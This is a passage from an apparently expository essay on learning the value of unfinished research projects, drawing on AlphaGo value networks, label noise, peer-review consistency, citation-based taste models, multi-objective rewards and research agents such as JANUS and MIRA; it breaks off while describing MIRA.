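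Azoulay and colleagues counted papers in a field and didn't follow individual unfinished projects. A leader's death also changed the research state. Collaborators lost a partner and that partner's knowledge. Outsiders found the field easier to enter, since they seem to have been reluctant to challenge a living leader. The study is good evidence that a field's direction depends on who leads it, but weaker evidence that two groups would rank the same projects differently.

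Drug development is a cleaner case, because one company can buy another's unfinished drug project and continue it or stop. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) found in *Killer Acquisitions* that buyers were less likely to continue developing a drug if it would compete with one they already sold. The effect was stronger when the buyer faced little other competition.

Suppose two unfinished drugs each cost 60 to complete. The first would earn 100, of which 70 would come from customers of a drug that the buyer already sells. The second would earn 90 and wouldn't compete with anything the buyer sells:

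| Drug | Value to an independent company | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 70 − 60 = −30 |
| Second | 90 − 60 = 30 | 90 − 60 = 30 |

The independent company should rank the first drug higher, and the buyer should drop it. The science is the same in both cases and the buyer may be just as capable, so the ranking reverses because the owners want different things. Even for someone who cares only about patients, the first drug is worth nothing under an owner who will shelve it, even if it would help patients more.

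Cunningham and colleagues estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied were of this kind. As with the abandoned internet proposals, it would be a mistake to call these drugs scientific failures.

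## How much noise and delay value learning can tolerate

The recorded outcome of a research project is often the wrong label for its value. If a company buys a promising drug and shelves it, for example, the records show only a project that failed. Outcomes also depend on luck, since a sound project can fail and a poor one can discover something by chance, and the most important results may take decades to arrive. It may still be possible to learn from such records, since the labels that trained AlphaGo's value network were also very noisy.

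### Learning a probability from wins and losses

Suppose Black wins 70% of games from a certain position. The record of any one game gives that position a label of 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, and neither is close to 0.7. A network can still learn the right number because of the way training measures its errors. McAllester (2017), in *AlphaGo*, a set of lecture slides, gives the rule, which is to choose the network that minimizes the average of

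(prediction − outcome)²

For this position, a prediction of 1 has an average squared error of 0.30, a prediction of 0.6 has 0.22, and a prediction of 0.7 has 0.21. Because 0.7 has the lowest error of any prediction, training moves the network towards the true probability even though no label equals it. The remaining error of 0.21 comes from luck in single games, so even a perfect value function would have it.

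The price of noise is that learning takes more data. If a project of some kind succeeds with probability p, the success rate in a sample of n such projects has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

When the success rate is near 50%, its standard error over 400 outcomes is 2.5 percentage points, so a measured rate of 55% is two standard errors above 50%. Detecting a 20-point gap at two standard errors takes 25 outcomes, and detecting a one-point gap takes 10,000.

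These figures are minimums. If the true rate is 55%, only half of all samples of 400 outcomes would reach the two-standard-error mark, and it takes samples of about 780 for 80% of them to reach it. If both rates are unknown, as when a funder compares two kinds of project, it takes 800 outcomes of each kind for a five-point gap to equal two standard errors.

No research state comes up 400 times, and most Go positions after the opening don't either. A value function therefore pools outcomes from similar states, such as all of a laboratory's projects that had a successful pilot experiment.

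### Random errors and systematic errors

Now suppose that the person who records the outcomes gets some of them wrong. If each label is wrong with probability e, whatever the project, the recorded success rate is

e + (1 − 2e)p

The gap between two kinds of project shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, so the data needed to detect it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)²:

| Share of labels that are wrong | True rates of 55% and 50% look like | Data needed | Outcomes |
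|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% and 50% | 1× | 400 |
| 10% | 54% and 50% | 1.6× | 625 |
| 30% | 52% and 50% | 6.25× | 2,500 |
| 45% | 50.5% and 50% | 100× | 40,000 |

Value learning can tolerate a lot of random error if there is plenty of data. The better kind of project still gets the higher estimated value as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

The estimated values, however, will be off. When 30% of labels are wrong, a project that is certain to fail seems to have a 30% chance of success, and one that is certain to succeed seems to have only a 70% chance. This can seriously mislead someone deciding whether a project is worth its cost, though it doesn't affect a choice between two projects that cost the same. Anyone who knows e can correct the estimates by solving the formula for p.

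Errors that depend on the kind of project are much worse. Suppose unconventional projects succeed 60% of the time and conventional ones 50%, but a third of the unconventional successes are recorded as failures. The records then show success rates of 40% for unconventional projects and 50% for conventional ones. Training a value function on more of these records would only reinforce the wrong ranking. The archive of internet proposals could mislead in the same way if authors with unusual ideas gave up on good ones sooner than other authors did.

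### Many states with one outcome

DeepMind's first value network, trained on human games, failed because of errors that its training positions shared. According to Maddison, 160,000 games supplied about 29 million positions, or roughly 180 per game, but the "effective sample size" was only the number of games. Neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and have the same result, so a network can reduce its error by recognizing the game and remembering who won. Silver and colleagues reported an average squared error of 0.19 on training positions and 0.37 on new ones. A later review, *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), also attributes the failure to the correlation between successive positions.

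Training on one position from each of 30 million self-play games instead gave an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was memorizing very little. Taking 200 positions from each of 150,000 games would have supplied as many labels, but only 150,000 independent results.

Research archives have the same weakness. If each project contributes m states, and the random errors in their labels have a correlation of ρ, then n labelled states are worth only about

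n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a laboratory has finished 50 projects and saved 200 weekly snapshots of each. It has 10,000 labelled states, which would be plenty if they were independent. But all 200 snapshots of a project share its final outcome, so ρ is 1 and the laboratory has 50 outcomes. The standard error on a 50% success rate is then seven points instead of half a point. Even if ρ were 0.5, the snapshots would be worth only about 100 outcomes.

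A laboratory can't run 30 million projects to solve this problem. When the work takes few resources to repeat, researchers can run AI agents many times from the same state, or pool the results of an agent's descendants, as the self-modifying Huxley-Gödel Machine does.

Another remedy is to learn more from each outcome. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, recorded each game's final margin as well as its winner. White receives extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second. If Black finishes seven points ahead on the board, Black would have won with any komi below seven and lost with any komi above it. One game can therefore supply a label for each of 41 values of komi.

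Their network learned to predict all 41 labels, and also which player would own each point of the board at the end. Its squared error was generally lower than an ordinary value network's, and a program using it won 67.6% of its games against one using the ordinary network. The labels distinguish a narrow defeat from a heavy one, although they aren't 41 independent outcomes, since they all come from one game. A research archive could similarly record how far each project fell short.

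### How often reviewers disagree

The easiest way to find out how noisy a label is would be to collect it twice. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did this in 2014, when its organizers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, who had chaired the conference's programme, describe the results for 166 papers:

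| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 22 | 21 |
| First committee rejects | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, about a quarter. Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the conference's usual rate, would have disagreed on about 36%. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and that about half the accepted papers would again have changed with a different committee. Authors can't settle the matter either, since co-authors disagree about the merits of their own papers about a third of the time.

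Cortes and Lawrence split each score from 2014 into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general harshness or leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after the organizers corrected for harshness, about half the remaining variation in the scores was opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

Averaging over several reviewers should remove much of the variance from personal opinion. With three independent reviewers per paper, that variance falls to 0.42, and the average scores of two committees should have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 0.42), or about 0.75. The measured correlation was only 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. One possible reason is that reviewers of the same paper discuss it and come to share errors, which averaging can't remove.

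Agreement between reviewers would not prove them right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. They therefore compared the reviewers' scores with citation counts seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced to other outlets, those with higher scores got more citations.

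The reviewers could apparently recognize weak papers but not rank good ones. Part of the difference could be statistical, because accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, which weakens any correlation. But a value function trained on such scores would probably be least reliable for the best work, where a funder most needs help.

### Agreement about research proposals

Experts agree even less about research that nobody has done yet. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had ten AI safety researchers score 135 proposals for experiments written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68%, counting only preferences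 held with strong confidence.

The disagreement rate shows how much data a label is worth. If two people each err at random with probability e, they disagree with probability D = 2e(1 − e). A little algebra gives

(1 − 2e)² = 1 − 2D

So a comparison on which experts disagree 32% of the time is worth 1 − 0.64, or 0.36, of an error-free one. The last column of this table applies the formula to the numbers of comparisons in the study:

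| Preferences counted | Agreement | Comparisons | Worth in error-free comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 | 22 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 76 | 14 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 | 0 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 | 23 |

Filtering improved the labels but discarded more than 80% of the comparisons, so the total information hardly changed. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement. Filtering is still sensible for a test, because a wrong label penalizes a model that is right. Someone training a value function might do about as well with all the first opinions. These figures are rough. An agreement rate of 53% is within sampling error of 50%, and if the true rate is 50%, the labels in the first row contain no information.

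Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. About a third arose because someone misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know of earlier work. More readers would help with these. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, which experiments might settle. But 21% arose because people weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, and in those cases there may be no correct label for an average to approach.

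For the final test, they also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that other experts agree with 77% of these labels. They tested AI models released between October 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, compared with 48% at lower reasoning effort. The rest, including Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, scored close to chance. With so few pairs, any of these scores could be off by about ten points in either direction.

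Part of Fable 5's shortfall came from a systematic error. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had missed, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to concentrate on this. Fable 5 matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 points.

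A low score on this test doesn't necessarily mean poor judgement about research. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that correctly predicted their results would lose points wherever the experts were wrong. On TasteVal, which used actual results for scoring, a model scored higher than the best expert.

### Learning from journals and citations

A field's institutions may contain more information than any one expert can give. Each editor's decision is noisy, but a journal's reputation reflects thousands of them. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced published papers to short pitches containing only the research question and theory. They labelled each pitch with its journal's standing, on a four-tier scale, and trained language models to predict the tier from the pitch.

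In management research, they compared the results with human and AI judges on 120 new pitches, 30 from each tier:

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 leading AI models, March 2026 | 31.1% |
| Majority vote of editors and editorial board members | 41.6% |
| Best specially trained model | 59.2% |

The trained model had only 4 billion parameters and learned from 4,479 labelled pitches. In seven other social sciences, the best trained model scored between 55% and 85.5%, but those fields had no human judges for comparison.

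This is good evidence that a model can extract a signal from labels on which individuals hardly agree. The human judges in management scored between 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The result is weaker evidence that the model has better judgement than the editors. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, so the majority vote contained a lot of noise. The model was also trained on thousands of examples of this task. And the pitches came from finished papers, whose authors may have reworded their questions once they knew the answers.

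Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million published up to 2024. Each pair came from the same field and year, and one paper had significantly more citations than the other. A model saw both titles and abstracts and had to pick the more cited paper. It scored a point only if it picked correctly with the papers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

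A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters improved from 69.7% to 82.7% after training on these pairs. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without that training. As in the test of safety proposals, the designers had removed the close calls, so the models would probably score lower on randomly chosen pairs of papers.

Gong and colleagues object to using citations as labels because citations take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. Their own labels avoid the delay, but editors' preferences also follow fashion, and a model trained on those labels learns to predict what editors publish, whether or not the research proves useful.

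Neither kind of label describes a half-finished project. The citation model took abstracts as input, which usually state the results, and the journal model was trained only on completed, published work. The safety proposals were for work that nobody had begun. This is like training a Go value network only on empty boards and finished games. The network might do well on both without learning anything about the middle game, which corresponds to the stage when a research group has some evidence and has to decide whether to continue.

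### When a few results are worth more than all the rest

Success and failure are easy to average because no single outcome can change the average much. Citations are harder to average because a few papers receive an enormous number. If one unfamiliar idea in 1,000 is worth 5,000, as in the earlier example, it takes about 100,000 ideas to estimate their average value with a standard error of 10%. For projects that succeed half the time, 100 outcomes give the same precision.

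The payoffs may also have no natural maximum. A common model for such cases is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a payoff exceeds x is

1/x^α, for x of 1 or more

A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more of the total coming from rare, huge payoffs:

| α | True average | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 4× |
| 1.5 | 3 | 8× |
| 1.2 | 6 | 64× |
| 1.1 | 11 | 2,048× |
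| 1 or less | None (infinite) | No amount is enough |

In the last row, the average of the results so far keeps growing as more arrive. V^π is defined only when the average is finite, so it would be undefined for such a project even with a fixed plan, budget and payoff.

Real payoffs do have a limit, if only because the number of people who could benefit is finite, but the value may depend on that limit. With α = 1, a limit of 1,000 gives an average payoff of 7.9, and a limit of 1,000,000 gives 14.8. Nobody could choose between these limits from an archive in which no payoff had come near either.

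Taking the logarithm of citation counts reduces the influence of the few very large ones. Cortes and Lawrence used the logarithm of 1 plus the number of citations, which is reasonable for measuring a correlation. But using it as the label for a value function can reverse the ranking of papers by average citations. Suppose paper A is certain to get 30 citations, while paper B has a 99% chance of getting 9 and a 1% chance of getting 9,999. B's average is about 109 citations, more than three times A's, but with base-10 logarithms A's average score is 1.49 and B's is only 1.03.

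Comparing papers in pairs has the same effect. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected total citations, which is higher for B, but their labels come from the citations that papers actually received. A gets more citations than B 99% of the time, so a model trained on such pairs would learn to rank A, the dependable paper, above B, the long shot.

Their definition adds up citations over an unlimited number of years, so the total may be infinite. They argue that two projects can still be compared. If one paper gets ten citations every year and another gets five, both totals grow forever, but the first paper is always ahead. The projects then have a definite order even though neither has a finite value. This comparison would not work if the lead kept switching between them.

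### Labels that arrive too late

Anyone building an archive of research projects has to choose how long to wait before labelling each one a success or failure. With a cut-off of five years, work such as du Toit's on continental drift counts as a failure. This error is systematic, since it affects only projects that take longer to succeed. A wait of 20 years gives more accurate labels, but they describe projects from a field that has since changed.

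Suppose a value function learns many rules of thumb, such as that projects with larger datasets do better, and that each rule has a 5% chance per year of reversing. The share of rules that are backwards after t years is

(1 − 0.9^t)/2

which is 26% after seven years and 44% after twenty. More records from the same period wouldn't help, because they would all support the outdated rule. Researchers' own judgement goes out of date in the same way, and faster in a field that moves quickly, but they can refresh it by following new experiments.

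Tong and colleagues tested for this by applying their models to papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs:

| Trained model | Papers up to 2024 | Papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 79.9% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 81.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 82.7% | 83.1% |

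The older Qwen2.5 models lost more than seven points, while the newer Qwen3 models lost none. Both had the same specialized training, so one explanation is that the Qwen3 models' general training included more recent text, which reflected the field's newer interests. If so, a value function trained on old labels may stay useful for longer when its general training is recent. But the papers from 2025 had had little time to collect citations, so the test measures only early popularity.

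Some researchers shorten the wait by using the speed at which citations arrive. This measure favours methods that other people can use immediately over ideas that need years of further work. Another standard remedy, from reinforcement learning, is to label an early state with the estimated value of a later one. If a project's third-year state has an estimated 40% chance of success, the value function can learn from a label of 0.4 for the first-year state in year 3, 17 years before a result in year 20. But any error in the later estimate carries over to the earlier one, and estimates for the latest states still have to come from real outcomes.

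### Predicting experiments instead of projects

An alternative is to train a model to predict the result of each experiment before anyone runs it. An AI company may run tens of thousands of experiments, far more than one person could study individually. Each result is a label that arrives within hours or days, before the field has changed much, and a project with 500 experiments supplies 500 labels instead of one. These labels are not fully independent, since one faulty dataset can affect many experiments, but together they should still contain much more information than a single final outcome.

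Such predictions would help a group decide which experiment to run next. Suppose an experiment uses 1 unit of resources, and a bad result would lead the group to stop the project, saving 10 units. If the model predicts a 2% chance of a bad result, the expected saving is 0.2 units and the group should skip the experiment. If it predicts a 30% chance, the expected saving is 3 units and the experiment is worth running.

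These predictions would supply some of the probabilities needed to calculate V^π, but not the payoffs. A model might correctly predict that one experiment will raise a test score by two points and that another will reveal why a method fails, but the group would still have to decide how much each result was worth.

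## Whether several kinds of payoff can be reduced to one number

A research project may yield a theorem, a software tool, trained people and knowledge of which methods fail. The return G is a single number, so someone has to decide how much of one payoff makes up for the loss of another. The alternative is to keep the payoffs apart and give each project a vector, which is a list of numbers in a fixed order:

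V^π(s) = (average theorem payoff, average tool payoff, …)

Each entry is an ordinary value under the policy π. Suppose three half-finished projects have the following values:

| Project | Theorems | Tools | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

One project dominates another if it is at least as good on every payoff and better on at least one. A and B both dominate C, so they score higher than C under any positive weights, and a group can drop C without agreeing on the weights. Neither A nor B dominates the other. *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the usual way to choose, which is to multiply each payoff by a weight, with weights that sum to 1, and add the results. A scores higher than B with the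 first pair of weights but lower with the second. This is a rank reversal, like the one between the specialist and the generalist, but it occurs even if the same people continue the work.

The weights don't have to be exact to choose between A and B. If w is the weight on theorems, A scores 2 + 6w and B scores 6 − 3w, so A leads whenever w is above 4/9. A funder who sets w at 0.5 and one who sets it at 0.9 should both choose A.

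Dominance settles fewer comparisons between projects as the number of payoffs grows. If two projects' scores on different payoffs are unrelated, the chance that either project beats the other on every payoff is 1/2 with two payoffs, 1/8 with four and 1/512 with ten.

### Learning each payoff separately

With linear weights, it makes no difference whether one combines the payoffs before or after averaging:

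E[w₁G₁ + w₂G₂] = w₁E[G₁] + w₂E[G₂]

A laboratory can therefore train one value function for theorems and another for tools, and choose the weights later. It couldn't do this if it recorded only the combined scores, because nobody can work out from A's score of 6.2 that A would score 3.8 under the other weights.

The equation applies when the policy for continuing the project is fixed. Suppose a group can finish a project in two ways. One yields 8 for theorems and 2 for tools, and the other yields 3 for theorems and 6 for tools. The optimal values are 8 for theorems and 6 for tools, which would give a score of 7 with equal weights. But no plan achieves both, and the better plan scores only 5. Combining optimal values learned separately will give too high a score whenever the payoffs compete for the same time and money.

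Averages are also not enough when only the best result counts, as when a group needs one good method and can try several. Suppose one approach always yields 5, and another has a 10% chance of yielding 30 and otherwise yields nothing. For a single try, the sure 5 is better, since the long shot averages 3. But the best of ten independent tries at the long shot averages

30 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 19.5

while the best of ten sure results is still 5. If all ten results counted, the sure approach would win by 50 to 30. A value function that had learned only the averages, 5 and 3, could not distinguish these two situations.

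The best set of ten tries is nine long shots and one sure result, which averages 20.3. The first sure result is useful as insurance, but a second would add nothing. So how much a project contributes depends on what else the group is doing.

One solution is to reward each step by how much it improves on the best result so far, as MIRA and *JANUS* both do. If three tries score 5, 0 and 30, the rewards are 5, 0 and 25, which add up to the best score. The return is then an ordinary sum, and V^π is well defined, but the research state has to include the best result so far because the value of another try depends on it. For a group with nothing yet, one more try is worth 5 with the sure approach and 3 with the long shot, but for a group that already has a 5, those values fall to 0 and 2.5.

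### Whether one reward is enough

David Silver, one of AlphaGo's designers, has defended single rewards on much more general grounds. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that maximizing a single reward could produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. Go is one of their examples. Researchers used to treat openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and had trouble combining the results. AlphaZero learned all of these skills, and how to combine them, from only the final win or loss. They write that a single reward can also represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

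Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose a fourth project, D, has values of 5 for theorems and 4 for tools. None of the other projects dominates it. But D scores higher than A only if the weight on theorems is below 0.4, and higher than B only if that weight is above 0.5, so no weight puts D first. A group that wanted reasonable results of both kinds might still choose D, because its lower value is 4, compared with 2 for A and 3 for B.

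The lower of the two values is also a single number, so this example counts against linear weights but not against single numbers in general. But such a rule makes learning the two values separately unreliable. A project with an even chance of yielding (10, 0) or (0, 10) has average values of (5, 5), which look balanced, although the project is certain to yield nothing of one kind.

Some priorities can't be expressed as a single number. Suppose a group always prefers the project with more theorem value and considers tools only to break ties. If all values are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the formula 11 × theorems + tools ranks projects correctly. But averages can differ by much less than 1. A project with 5.01 for theorems and 0 for tools should beat one with 5 for theorems and 10 for tools, yet the formula scores them 55.11 and 65. Any larger multiplier would fail for some smaller difference.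 Few research groups are likely to have such absolute priorities, so this limit probably matters less in practice than the one on compromises.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that learns about each payoff separately can adapt almost at once when its goals change, while an agent that has only observed a combined reward has to learn again. This seems their most useful point for valuing research, because an archive of projects may outlast several changes of priorities.

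The two papers are partly about different questions. Silver and colleagues ask what would make an agent intelligent, and suggest that many different rewards would produce similar abilities. Whether a squirrel was rewarded for eating, surviving or avoiding pain, it would need to see, move and remember. This doesn't help a funder choose between projects A and B, because the choice of reward determines which project ranks first.

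### When neither project is better

Perhaps A and B have no correct order even for one person with settled priorities. Chang (2017) defends this possibility in *Hard Choices* with what she calls the small improvement argument. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but this person still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. The sorbet and the plain pie therefore weren't equally tasty, because if they had been, the cream would have made the pie tastier than the sorbet.

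A mathematician may likewise rank neither a theorem project nor a tool project above the other, and making the theorem slightly stronger may not change that. Chang denies that such choices are hard merely because people lack information, since people can judge what tastes better to them and still find the choice hard. The lack of a common unit is not enough to explain the difficulty either, because people can often rank things without one. In her view the two options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. They are comparable and similar in overall value, but too different in kind to be equal.

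A range of weights produces the same pattern. Suppose the mathematician accepts any weight on theorems between 0.4 and 0.5. B leads by 4.8 to 4.4 at 0.4, and A leads by 5 to 4.5 at 0.5. Raising A's theorem value from 8 to 8.2 still leaves B ahead at 0.4, so the small improvement does not put A ahead at every weight. C loses to both A and B throughout the range. This only models the pattern, and Chang would not accept it as an explanation. She argues that if the right answer were merely indeterminate, we could reasonably settle the matter arbitrarily, and hard choices would not be hard.

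A value function that outputs one number must rank project A above, below or level with project B. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents designed as optimizers therefore can't recognize hard choices. Listing the projects that no other project dominates doesn't solve the problem, because the list mixes hard choices with ties and easy choices. For example, a project that scores 100 and 1 on two kinds of payoff doesn't dominate one that scores 1 and 2, but almost anyone would prefer the first. Wang suggests that combining several models might help. A simpler precaution would be to report the scores over a range of weights, so that people could see when the order of two projects depended on a judgement they hadn't made.

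### Criteria as voters

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem in choosing between theories. Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that scientists can rationally weigh these differently, so there is no single correct rule for combining them.

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, raises a more serious difficulty by treating each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories. Applied to three research projects, the rankings might be as follows:

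| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | X | Y | Z |
| Tools | Y | Z | X |
| Trained people | Z | X | Y |

X is better than Y on two of three criteria, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. Deciding each comparison by a majority of the criteria therefore produces a cycle rather than a ranking.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every other voting rule has some comparable defect. He set four conditions. The rule must work for any set of rankings. If every voter prefers X to Y, the rule must rank X above Y. The order of X and Y must depend only on how the voters rank those two. No voter may be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. With three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. Arrow's theorem seems to imply that there are no acceptable rules for choosing theories, whereas Kuhn thought there were too many.

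Okasha considers several ways out:

| Way out | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Choose between only two theories | Scientists often have more than two to choose from |
| Let fit with the data decide, and use other criteria only to break ties | Data contain random errors, so the closest fit may not be the best theory |
| Pick the best theory without ranking the rest | Similar impossibility results hold under reasonable conditions |
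| Assume that some combinations of rankings never occur | This requires a fixed link between criteria, such as simpler theories always being less accurate |
| Measure how well each theory does, in a way that allows comparisons between criteria | Only some criteria allow such measurements |

He finds the last one, from the economist Amartya Sen, the most promising. It requires numbers for each criterion that allow some comparison between criteria. Such comparison is possible if every criterion has a true zero and no negative values, because percentages then make sense. A scientist can then say that one theory has 10% less scope than another but is 15% more accurate.

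For research projects, one rule of this kind multiplies the payoffs. A scores 8 × 2 = 16, B scores 18 and D scores 20, so D, the compromise that no linear weights would select, comes first. Counting a tool's users in dozens doesn't change the order, since it divides every product by 12. But squaring the theorem value before multiplying is just as consistent with Arrow's conditions, and it puts A first, with 128 against 100 for D and 54 for B. As Okasha acknowledges, avoiding Arrow's result in this way brings back Kuhn's problem of too many acceptable rules.

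In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) replies to two philosophers on whether Arrow's theorem threatens science. Michael Morreau argues that a theory could not have been more or less simple than it is, so many of the rankings that Arrow's first condition allows can never occur. This is less reassuring for research projects, which can be ranked in almost any order by their prospects of yielding theorems or tools. Jacob Stegenga accepts the threat but thinks Sen's way of avoiding it is rarely available. Okasha sees little real disagreement with Stegenga, since he had claimed only that Sen's method works in some cases.

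A value function can be trained to predict measured payoffs, such as the number of people who use a tool, or trained on experts' rankings under separate criteria. Arrow's theorem is a greater problem for the second kind, because rankings contain less information than measurements. Neither kind of data determines how many users are worth as much as one theorem, so people still have to decide that.

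### Extra outcomes that help learning

Recording several outcomes can be useful even if only one of them matters in the end. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) trained the network of KataGo, an open-source Go program, to predict the final score and which player would own each point of the board, as well as who would win, so that it would learn more from each game. The multi-labelled network described earlier had made similar predictions, but KataGo learned entirely from games against itself.

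Suppose a player loses because the network misjudged one corner. The loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the network got wrong. If the network also predicts who will own each point, its largest errors will be in that corner, and training can correct them directly. Wu found that the extra predictions made learning noticeably more efficient, even after the program had reached about professional strength. With these predictions and several other improvements, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, using the equivalent of about 1.4 years of processing on a single graphics chip, compared with about 74 for ELF.

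A research archive could similarly record whether each project's pilot worked, whether its data were sound and whether anyone used its tools. A value function trained to predict all of these might learn more from each failure than one trained only on the label "failed". The gain is less certain than in Go, where the score and the ownership of the board completely determine the winner, because no such rule connects a successful pilot to a project's eventual worth. Wu also notes that there is little theory about when extra predictions help.

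### Three scores for each proposal

*JANUS*, published in October 2026, uses several scores to choose experiments. One part of the system proposes experiments, and a language model called the world model judges them before the system runs any. It estimates the three quantities mentioned earlier, which have these definitions:

- **Value improvement** is the expected increase in the best test score so far.
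- **Information gain** is the expected fall in uncertainty about which direction to pursue next. If two directions are equally likely to be the best, the uncertainty is 1 bit. An experiment that always shifts the odds to 90:10 one way or the other reduces it to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53.
- **Exploration utility** is the expected future improvement from new options that the result would open up within the remaining budget. If an experiment has a 30% chance of opening up work that would add 10 points, its exploration utility is 3.

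Points and bits can't simply be added. The world model instead compares proposals in pairs, estimating how likely one is to be better than the other on each quantity. JANUS converts these estimates into scores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

priority = (improvement + β × information + γ × exploration) / (1 + β + γ)

The weights β and γ change with recent progress and the remaining budget. Suppose one proposal scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 on the three quantities, and another scores 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7. If β and γ are both 0.25, the first leads 0.68 to 0.45. If both are 1, the second leads 0.60 to 0.47.

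Unlike theorems and tools, these three quantities are not separate payoffs. Information and new options matter to JANUS only because they may lead to a higher test score later, so an accurate V^π would already include them. This is also why the weights should change, since information is worth nothing to an agent with no budget left to use it. The formula is a rough substitute for a long calculation, and it may count some benefits twice, because a result that shows a method works can both reduce uncertainty and open up new options.

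The main test used 30 machine-learning research tasks, with five hours on one graphics chip for each. On every measure, 0 corresponds to the weakest of the human-designed methods supplied for comparison and 50 to the strongest. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent:

| System | Language model | Average test score | Tasks on which it beat every human method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 38.9 | 11 |
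| JANUS | DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 41.1 | 13 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 16 |
| JANUS | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.9 | 17 |
| JANUS combined with Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.8 | 19 |

JANUS did better with both language models, but only by one or two tasks out of 30, and switching to the stronger model made a bigger difference. On three further tasks, Codex needed more experiments than JANUS to reach the same result. On average, it needed 7.5 times as many for training a small language model, 2.2 times as many for speeding up a piece of code and 1.5 times as many for predicting maize traits.

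The designers also tried a version of JANUS that pursued only immediate improvement and one that emphasized exploration. Both did worse than the full system on all three of these tasks, which is evidence that a good judge of experiments has to consider more than the next test score. But the designers didn't try a version with a fixed mixture of the three quantities, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from changing the weights along the way.

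## Research agents trained to value their own unfinished work

*JANUS* scores a proposed experiment by asking a language model what to expect from it. MIRA instead carries many projects through to the end, records how each one went, and learns from the outcomes what its unfinished projects are worth. The Huxley-Gödel Machine and PrimeScientist estimate the worth of a piece of unfinished work by averaging the results of everything developed from it so far, without training a value function.

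### How MIRA works

Samanta and colleagues, who work at Meta, Columbia University and Tel Aviv University, published MIRA in October 2026. A project runs in rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. A repository (a folder that keeps every saved version of its files) holds the persistent record of the project. The record contains the current product, such as a formula or a program, along with past experiments, results and notes.
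2. A language model called the curator searches the record and assembles a summary of the evidence that matters for the next decision. The summary always includes the task, the latest score and the remaining budget.
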